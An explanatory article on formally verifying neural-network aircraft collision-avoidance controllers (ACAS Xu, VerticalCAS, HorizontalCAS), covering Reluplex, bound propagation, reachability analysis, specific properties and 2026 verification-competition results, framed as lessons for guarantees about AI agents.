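# What verifying neural aircraft collision-avoidance controllers teaches about guarantees for AI agents

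## The collision-avoidance system, its neural version and what a proof about it says

An aircraft collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, predicts whether any is about to come dangerously close, and tells the pilot how to avoid it. It is the last layer of protection, after altitude rules and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder, and an instruction from the system, such as "descend" or "strong left turn", is an advisory.

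Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large aircraft. TCAS is now compulsory on large airliners worldwide. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces its hand-written rules with a large table of numbers. Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks in one member of the ACAS X family, and since 2017 they and others have tried to prove that such networks are safe.

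Similar questions about proof now come up for language-model agents. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it works as an agent when it carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. For instance, an agent repairing a program might search the files, change one of them, run the tests and choose its next step based on the test output.

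### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the mildest climb or descent that gives enough separation. It also has many special-case rules, and changing any of them can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

ACAS X starts instead from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model has states (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the advisories), a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty for what happens. The probabilities account for the intruder's random accelerations and the pilot's variable delay in responding. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing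 an advisory carries a small one, to discourage constant alerts.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proofs are meant to rule out this event. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these dimensions to a 1969 study group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which used the distances pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses in 1968.

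The designers solve the decision process by dynamic programming, which works backward from the moment of possible collision. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the procedure on a grid of relative altitude against time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a collision costs 100, an alert costs 1, and both aircraft are at the same height with one second remaining. Without an advisory, the ownship stays at that height with probability 0.5, so the expected cost is 50. With a climb advisory, that probability falls to 0.25, so the expected cost is 25 plus 1 for the alert, or 26. The program stores both figures and takes 26 as the cost of being in that state, provided that descending has no lower expected cost. It then moves back one second and uses 26 to compute expected costs there, as it used 100 here.

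In general notation, with costs as negative rewards, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the repeated updates converge. The finished table holds one score for every pair of state and advisory.

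Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and some of it surprised engineers who had spent years on TCAS. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and some time remains, waiting can be the best action, because an early alert might send the ownship the wrong way and have to be reversed later.

In flight the system repeats a short calculation every second. The sensors are imperfect, so the tracking software produces a set of possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$. ACAS X averages the table's scores over that set,

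$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)},a),$$

after adjusting them with "online costs", extra penalties that, for example, discourage descents close to the ground.

### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, issues only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, because many unmanned aircraft climb and descend too slowly to rely on vertical maneuvers. The part that chooses turns takes seven inputs.

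| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| $\theta$ | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians |
| $\psi$ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | radians |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| $\tau$ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
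| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory | one of five |

The system chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

With seven inputs, the grid of states is very large, and dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware holds that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore wanted a version for older equipment, and estimated in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

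Julian, Lopez and colleagues were the first to propose a neural replacement, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They trained one network of about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000 but was 50 times slower than the table. The slowdown is a serious problem because up to 30 intruders may be present and each needs many evaluations within one second. To speed it up, they trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Only one network runs for any given state, and the set is slightly faster than the table.

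*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first proofs about a set of networks of this kind. Each network takes the five remaining inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 units, and outputs five scores, the lowest of which marks the best advisory. (In Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's paper, the networks have 45 units per layer and the highest score marks the best advisory.) All of them are ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

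Each network has 13,305 parameters. Each unit in the first hidden layer has five weights and a constant, so that layer has $50 \times 6 = 300$ parameters. The other five hidden layers have $50 \times 51 = 2{,}550$ each, or 12,750 in total, and the output layer has $5 \times 51 = 255$. All 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. This agrees with the "less than 3MB" reported in the Reluplex paper.

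A network of this size only approximates the table. The single large network picked a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the table's states. Reaching that accuracy required a training penalty that was heavier for errors that might change which advisory scored best. The penalty also widened the gap between the best score and the runner-up, so the online costs no longer affected the choice as the designers intended, and Julian and colleagues had to retrain the small networks to account for those costs.

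The 45 networks were an early prototype. The 2025 review by Katz, Moss and colleagues describes ACAS X as a table and lists neural compression as research. Researchers have nevertheless long used the prototype as a test problem, and *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, still does. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also built two open-source imitations, VerticalCAS for climbs and descents and HorizontalCAS for turns, which they call "notional examples". These are simpler than the originals. In HorizontalCAS, for example, the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, so each network needs only three inputs.

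### The form of a guarantee

Every proof about these systems has the same form:

> For all starting states in S, and all behaviour that the model M allows, property P holds.

S is a set of situations. M is the dynamics model, the equations and limits the researchers assume for how aircraft, pilots and sensors behave. P is the specification, which defines exactly what the system must or must not do. A single counterexample, meaning a situation in S where P fails under M, refutes the claim that P holds throughout S.

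An open-loop property concerns one output of the network for a given range of inputs. No time passes, so the property barely depends on M. The Reluplex paper proves one such property for the network that covers $\tau = 0$, when vertical separation is already lost, and a previous advisory of clear of conflict. If the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, "strong right" gets the best score. The result is correct, but even at 400 feet the aircraft are within the limits of a near mid-air collision, so the property describes a sensible reaction to an event that the system exists to prevent. Julian and Kochenderfer call such open-loop properties "only sanity checks".

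A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time, when each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) state one in full in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. S contains the states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, about ten nautical miles. Under M both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors make no errors. P is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally while $\tau$ is zero. A proof is worth more, but is harder to get, if M also covers a turning intruder, as in HorizontalCAS, which allows turns of up to one degree per second.

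A guarantee can be true and still fail to protect anyone, because the property P may be the wrong one to prove, the model M may not match the world, or the running system may differ from the one the researchers analysed.

Reluplex describes a property that turned out to be wrong. The property required that clear of conflict never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, and 35 networks had counterexamples. The paper accepts this behaviour because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. Counterexamples exposed that mistake. A property that is true but too weak, such as the one about the intruder at 400 feet, produces no counterexamples, so someone has to notice the weakness by reading the property.

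The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how a reasonable assumption in M can fail. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilot told to climb obeyed an air traffic controller instead and descended, colliding with the other aircraft, whose pilot was following the TCAS instruction. No one had proved TCAS safe in the sense meant here, but its logic assumed that pilots comply, and a proof with that assumption in M would not have applied to this collision.

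An open-loop proof about the 45 networks examines the scores that one network gives for one exact state, but ACAS Xu, as its designers describe it, averages scores over many possible states and adds online costs before choosing an advisory. The aircraft may therefore receive a different advisory from the one with the best score in the proof, even if the proof is correct.

### Sound methods, complete methods and simulation

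A proof method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe under its stated assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer's method computes a set that contains every position the two aircraft can reach, and perhaps some that they cannot. If the set contains no near mid-air collision, none is possible under M. If it does contain one, that collision may be real or may involve only positions the aircraft cannot reach.

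A complete method removes that doubt because, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real violation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues show on paper that their Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. But a complete method can still take too long to be practical, and their program ran out of time on the property that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. For speed, the program also used rounded arithmetic, which they acknowledge "does not guarantee soundness".

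In simulation, engineers instead draw a finite number of encounters from an encounter model, a probability distribution over how two aircraft meet, then run the system in each and estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen simulated 10 million encounters. The probability was $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ for the table, $1.846 \times 10^{-4}$ for the first set of small networks, and $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ for the final set, slightly better than the table. They point out that such runs cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. But their simulations included sensor noise, which Bak and Tran's model leaves out.

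These probabilities are small but not zero. Both the table and the networks had some simulated encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision, so the statement "no near mid-air collision, in any encounter that this simulation allows" is false for both. Proving it would require a smaller S or a more restrictive M.

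## Proving what one network outputs

An open-loop property covers too many inputs to test one by one, so a verification program searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. For example, if the property is that the network never advises a turn when the intruder is far away, the program looks for an input where the intruder is far away and the network advises a turn. If the program proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs. Like any open-loop result, such a proof cannot show that two aircraft stay apart.

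### Why the search is hard

Without ReLUs, each layer of a network would only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the whole network would be one linear function. Standard solvers handle linear problems quickly. A ReLU makes the network nonlinear because it switches between two cases. It is active when it passes on its weighted sum and inactive when it outputs zero. Fixing the case of every ReLU makes the problem linear again, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of cases.

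In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they turn any instance of 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute one condition:

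$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. Adding the results for $n$ conditions gives $n$ exactly when all of them hold. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP fast, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. However, NP-completeness doesn't establish a minimum running time, and it concerns the hardest networks to verify that anyone could construct. Networks trained for a practical task can be much easier to verify.

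### Reluplex on a network with two ReLUs

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value is outside its bounds, simplex moves it back inside and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, $b$ for its input and $f$ for its output. Their trial values can temporarily violate $f = \max(0,b)$, and Reluplex corrects these violations the same way it corrects out-of-bounds values.

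Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, two ReLUs and one output $y$:

$$b_1 = x, \quad b_2 = -x, \quad y = f_1 + f_2.$$

The output is the absolute value of $x$. The paper describes it as equal to the input, which is true here because the example uses only inputs of zero or more. The property to check is that the output stays below 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1. Reluplex searches for a violation, meaning values with $0 \le x \le 1$ and $0.5 \le y \le 1$. It starts with every variable at zero.

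| What is wrong | Repair | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ is below 0.5 | raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $y \ne f_1 + f_2$ | raise $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $f_1 \ne \max(0, b_1)$ | raise $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b_1 \ne x$ | raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b_2 \ne -x$ | lower $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

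Now every equation, bound and ReLU rule holds, so $x = 0.5$ is a counterexample and the property is false. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of the others, and before the program can change that variable directly, it has to rewrite the equation with a different variable on the left. The table leaves out these rewrites, which are called pivots, and a query about a large network can need millions of them.

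Suppose instead that the property is that the output stays below 1.5 for the same inputs, which is true. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $b_1$ does too, and $b_2$ lies between −1 and 0. So $f_1$ is at most 1, $f_2$ is 0, and $y$ is at most 1, which means no input can violate the property.

The program did not have to choose a case for either ReLU in these examples. When repairs to one ReLU keep failing, it splits the search in two. In one branch the ReLU is active, with $b \ge 0$ and $f = b$, and in the other it is inactive, with $b \le 0$ and $f = 0$. The property holds only if both branches are impossible. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues had the program split a ReLU only after five repairs. After each split it recalculated the bounds on other variables, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the rest was active or inactive.

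They also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi quickly answered the three queries for which it needed no split, and timed out on the other five. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two answered two queries each and the other two answered none.

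### Bounds first, then branching

Most later programs first compute bounds on the output and split only where the bounds are too loose to decide. An early example is Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) describe in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*.

We want to prove that the two-ReLU network from earlier never outputs more than 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 1. The simplest method is to bound each value with an interval. Both $b_1$ and $b_2$ lie between −1 and 1, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1 because the two ReLUs cannot both be active at once, but the interval calculation doesn't account for this.

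Neurify keeps track of this by writing its bounds as formulas in the input. If $b$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,b \;\le\; \max(0,b) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(b-l).$$

Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $f_1$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $f_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels the $x$, so $y$ is at most 1, which proves the property without a split.

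The lines are still approximations, and sometimes they are too loose to prove a property that is true. For example, they can't prove that the output is never less than the input. The lower lines are $x/2$ for $f_1$ and $-x/2$ for $f_2$, which together show only that $y \ge 0$. This bound allows $y = 0$ at $x = 1$, which would violate the property. Neurify then runs the real network on $x = 1$ and gets 1, so the violation is a false alarm. Next, it splits on a ReLU. In the branch with $x \ge 0$, the output is exactly $x$, and in the branch with $x \le 0$, it is exactly $-x$, which is at least $x$. The property holds in both branches, which completes the proof.

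Alternating between bounds and splits in this way is called branch and bound. Only ReLUs whose input can have either sign need the lines, and in most networks these are a small share of the total. Neurify splits these ReLUs, starting with those that most influence the output, and the result is exact once it has split them all. Splitting the input range instead works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but badly for an image with thousands of pixels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

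### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, numbered φ1 to φ10. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one. The times below exclude runs that hit the time limit.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 (low scores are better) | 45 | held for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
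| φ2 | In the same situations, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | With an intruder directly ahead and approaching, clear of conflict is not the advisory | 42 | held for all | 7.8 |
| φ4 | With a slower intruder directly ahead and moving away, clear of conflict is not the advisory | 42 | held for all | 3.5 |
| φ5 | With an intruder nearby and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | held | 5.4 |
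| φ6 | With an intruder sufficiently far away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | held | 50.1 |
| φ7 | With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| φ8 | With large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | failed | 11.1 |
| φ9 | With an intruder nearby after a weak right, the advisory is strong left | 1 | held | 27.7 |
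| φ10 | With a far-away intruder, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | held | 5.5 |

The 41 proofs of φ1 took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours each. Together they needed about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$. The deepest chain of splits in each proof involved, on average, 47 of the 300 ReLUs.

Some of the properties cover much less than their short descriptions suggest. φ7 covers the full range of all five inputs, including every angle, every distance up to 60,760 feet, and every speed up to 1,200 feet per second (with a minimum of 100 for the ownship). It is the only property that covers a whole input space, and the only one on which Reluplex got no answer at all. φ1 applies only when the intruder is more than 55,947 feet away, the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 780 miles per hour), and the intruder is flying at 60 or less (about 41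 miles per hour). These conditions cover roughly one part in 5,000 of φ7's volume, and few real encounters would meet them. φ3 covers about one part in 40 million of φ7's volume, because it requires a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and high speeds for both aircraft.

The counterexample to φ8 exposed a fault in the network: its advisory for that input differed from the one in the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

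### A property that failed and was then accepted

φ2 is the property whose failures Katz and colleagues accepted, on the ground that the networks are biased toward repeating the previous advisory. They had tested it only on networks for which that advisory was a turn.

This explanation is incomplete because φ2 fails only if all four turns score better than clear of conflict. A bias toward repeating a weak left would explain why weak left scores better, but the paper does not explain why the other three turns do, including those in the opposite direction.

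Later results raise a further doubt about whether a bias toward repeating the previous advisory explains the failures of φ2. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. One benchmark tests φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, which makes 186 cases. The report numbers the cases without naming the property, but they very probably run in order from φ1 to φ10, because that order places the failures of φ3 and φ4 on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded from those properties. If the order is right, φ2 also fails on five of the nine networks for which the previous advisory was clear of conflict. A bias toward repetition should favor clear of conflict on those networks, so it cannot explain why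 that advisory comes last. On the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested for φ2, the same order gives 34 failures where they had 35, so one of the 2017 counterexamples may not have been genuine.

φ2 was also an odd property to choose. The aircraft follows the advisory with the best score, so it matters little whether clear of conflict comes fourth or fifth. A network could satisfy φ2 everywhere and still order a turn in every situation that φ2 covers. φ8 is better written in this respect. It concerns the advisory the network would actually select, and it explicitly allows for repetition by accepting either weak left or clear of conflict.

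A failed property shows only that the network and the specification disagree. For φ8, the researchers could independently check which was at fault by looking up the table's answer. For φ2, they relied on an explanation they found after seeing the counterexamples. That may be reasonable, since engineers often learn what they want from a system by watching it do something unexpected. But the paper reports no attempt to write the exception into the property and prove the corrected version, which would have been the natural next step. The contest still uses the original φ2, so a "violated" result there does not necessarily mean that a network is faulty.

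### Local robustness

Properties like these need someone who knows what a good advisory looks like. Local robustness is easier to specify, because it only requires the network's answer to stay the same under small changes to the input. A network is locally robust at an input $x$ with radius $\delta$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network gives } x' \text{ and } x \text{ the same advisory.}$$

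The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change in any single input, so the condition covers a small box around $x$.

Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to five arbitrary inputs could change the advisory of one ACAS Xu network, using five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For one input, Reluplex found a change of advisory within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025. For another, the network was robust at all five radii, but the proof took 6 seconds for 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1.

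Even the largest of these boxes is tiny compared with the input space. If each of the five inputs is scaled to a range of length 1, a box of radius 0.1 fills $0.2^5$ of the space, or about 0.03%, and a box of radius 0.01 fills about three billionths. Covering the whole space with such boxes would take a very large number of proofs, and some would have to fail, because no input on the boundary between two advisories can be robust.

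Choosing the regions carefully can cover more of the space. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) started from 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advisories and grouped nearby inputs that had the same advisory. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each region. They proved that the network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 regions, and never gives particular wrong advisories in another 52. One region, where the network always outputs clear of conflict, contains all inputs whose differences from a central point, summed over the five input variables, total at most 0.28. With the same scaling as before, that is at most 0.05% of the space. Even if all 177 regions were that large and none overlapped, they would cover only about 8%.

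Starting from known advisories also deals with another weakness of local robustness. The definition only requires the network to give the same advisory throughout a box, so a network that always gives the wrong one there still counts as robust.

Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other. The two copies' scores for each advisory must differ by no more than a fixed amount, so the advisory can still change at a boundary. But proving this involves twice as many ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to the small region that made the local proofs manageable. In 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

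### What verification programs could do by 2026

Three programs in the 2026 contest each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. One of the three, PyRAT, comes from the French research organisation CEA. The table compares it with Reluplex, again on the assumption that the cases run in order.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
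|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 networks proved, about 2.7 hours each | 45 networks proved, 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each |
| φ6 | proved in 50.1 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| φ7 | timed out | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| φ8 | counterexample in 11.1 hours | counterexample in 1.4 seconds |
| φ9 | proved in 27.7 hours | proved in 2.1 seconds |

The network sometimes advises a strong turn despite large vertical separation, a behavior Reluplex could neither find nor rule out. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but much of it comes from better methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that computes bounds but never branches, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

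The contest's other benchmarks involve very different networks and properties. Many concern the local robustness of image classifiers. Others require a prediction error to stay within limits, or an output to rise whenever an input does. In this selection, "settled" means a program found a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
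| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | parts of the input space | 186 of 186 settled |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | small changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 proved |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | changes of 1/255 per pixel value | disputable, see below |
| TLL, networks of a special structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | a whole square of inputs | 32 of 32 settled |
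| cersyve, control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 settled |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN won the contest by combining bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. On a benchmark that includes deliberately hard robustness cases, it settled 38 of 60.

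A program that uses a sound method can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample on the main benchmarks. Agate had 955 such errors, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

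False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually detect a false proof only when another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any other program. That might be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound programs. Other benchmarks have answers known in advance, including one that encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four programs answered all 100 correctly. Ladner and colleagues give as a long-term goal requiring programs to output proofs that others can check.

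The VGGNet16 result covers only the tested photographs and changes to them up to the tested size. A proof over a whole input space covers every possible input, but the contest includes such proofs mainly for networks with few inputs. The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the properties to be proved are randomly generated limits on the output. The cersyve benchmark is closer to a practical safety question. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of how the controlled system moves, and a certificate, which is a function that marks some states as safe. The properties are that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints, and that a system starting in a marked state always moves to another marked state. Three programs settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for six. The networks were less than a third the size of one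 ACAS Xu network.

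## Proving separation by computing every reachable state

Forward reachability is a way to prove that two aircraft stay apart. It starts from every situation in which an encounter could begin and computes the reachable set, which is all the states the aircraft can later get into under the dynamics model.

The exact reachable set is too complicated to compute, so Julian and Kochenderfer compute a larger set that is certain to contain it, called an over-approximation. They cut the state space into small boxes, called cells, and treat each cell as either wholly reachable or wholly unreachable. The procedure has five steps:

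1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, bound where the aircraft could be one second later, starting from any point in the cell.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps those bounds. These cells are the reachable set for the next second.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set contains a collision or stops changing.

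Step 2 consists of open-loop queries. Julian and Kochenderfer answered them with ReluVal, a program that bounds a network's outputs much as Neurify does and is fast on small regions.

### One VerticalCAS cell, one second

In this analysis of VerticalCAS the intruder flies level. The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $h$, the ownship's climb rate, $v$, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, $\tau$, and the previous advisory. If the ownship accelerates upward at $a$ for one second, then

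$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

Suppose a cell covers states in which the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. ReluVal finds that the network could issue either "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "clear of conflict" in this cell. In the strictest version of the dynamics model, a pilot told to descend accelerates downward at exactly 12.2 ft/s², and a pilot told "clear of conflict" may choose any acceleration from −3 to 3 ft/s².

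| Advisory | Lowest $h'$ (feet) | Highest $h'$ (feet) | Range of $v'$ (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 200 − 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 | 210 − 0 + 6.1 = 216.1 | −12.2 to −10.2 |
| Clear of conflict | 200 − 2 − 1.5 = 196.5 | 210 − 0 + 1.5 = 211.5 | −3 to 5 |

Some combinations within these ranges are impossible. For example, $h'$ can be 196.5 only if the ownship climbed as hard as the model allows, so it cannot also be descending at the end of the second. To exclude such cases, the program uses the fact that $a$ cancels in

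$$2h' + v' = 2h - v,$$

which must lie between 398 and 420 here. An $h'$ of 196.5 with a $v'$ of −3 would give 390.

If the neighbouring cells are all the same size as this one, the remaining part of the clear-of-conflict region overlaps 11 of them. The program marks all 11, lowers $\tau$ by one second, and expands each in the same way.

### Why one unchanged set is enough

The encounter may continue after $\tau$ reaches zero. An intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed stays within 500 feet horizontally, so the aircraft may need vertical separation indefinitely.

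From then on, however, $\tau$ stays at zero, and the program applies the same calculation, $F$, every second. If $R_t$ is the reachable set after $t$ seconds, then $R_{t+1} = F(R_t)$. Once two successive sets are equal, so are all later ones:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t \;\Rightarrow\; R_{t+2} = F(R_{t+1}) = F(R_t) = R_{t+1}.$$

If the set of reachable states has stopped changing and contains no collisions, no collision can happen at any later time. This covers intruders that arrive later from above or below, because the program re-adds the cells at the largest altitude differences at every step. The sets could in principle cycle forever, but they settled in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance experiments. For VerticalCAS, they settled 29 seconds after $\tau$ reached zero.

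### How much the pilot's response can vary

The VerticalCAS proof used 653,600 cells. Checking each advisory in each cell for each of the nine networks took 52.5 million queries, which ReluVal completed in 5.54 CPU-hours, or less than half a millisecond per query. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened every acceleration range by $\delta$ on both sides to see how far a pilot could depart from the nominal response before the proof failed.

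| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

At $\delta = 5$, the proof covers every acceleration that VerticalCAS's design model allows for a climb or descent advisory. For the clear-of-conflict advisory, the design model allows accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s² up or down, but the proof covers only those up to 8 ft/s². The design model also lets the intruder accelerate vertically by up to an eighth of gravity, or about 4 ft/s², while the proof assumes the intruder stays level. Julian and Kochenderfer expected to need a narrower model for the proof. Dynamic programming can give little weight to an unlikely series of accelerations, but a proof has to cover every series its model allows.

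Accounting for pilot delay made many collisions reachable, even with $\delta = 0$. To model a pilot who responds up to three seconds late, the program let the ownship follow any of the last three advisories. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory to climb passes above the intruder, and the network may then switch to advising a climb. By then the pilot may be following the earlier instruction to descend, and the reversals can continue until the aircraft collide.

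Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this by adding a rule outside the network. Whenever the network would reverse the advisory's direction a second time, the system keeps the previous advisory. With this rule, no collision was reachable despite the three-second delay. They report this only for nominal accelerations, so the proof does not cover a pilot who responds late and also deviates from the nominal acceleration.

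### Turns, speeds and sensor error in HorizontalCAS

Turning makes the bounds harder to compute because the equations of motion contain sines and cosines. Julian and Kochenderfer bound each term separately and add the results, which gives a looser region than for VerticalCAS. They also retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, because bounds in terms of range and angle were even looser.

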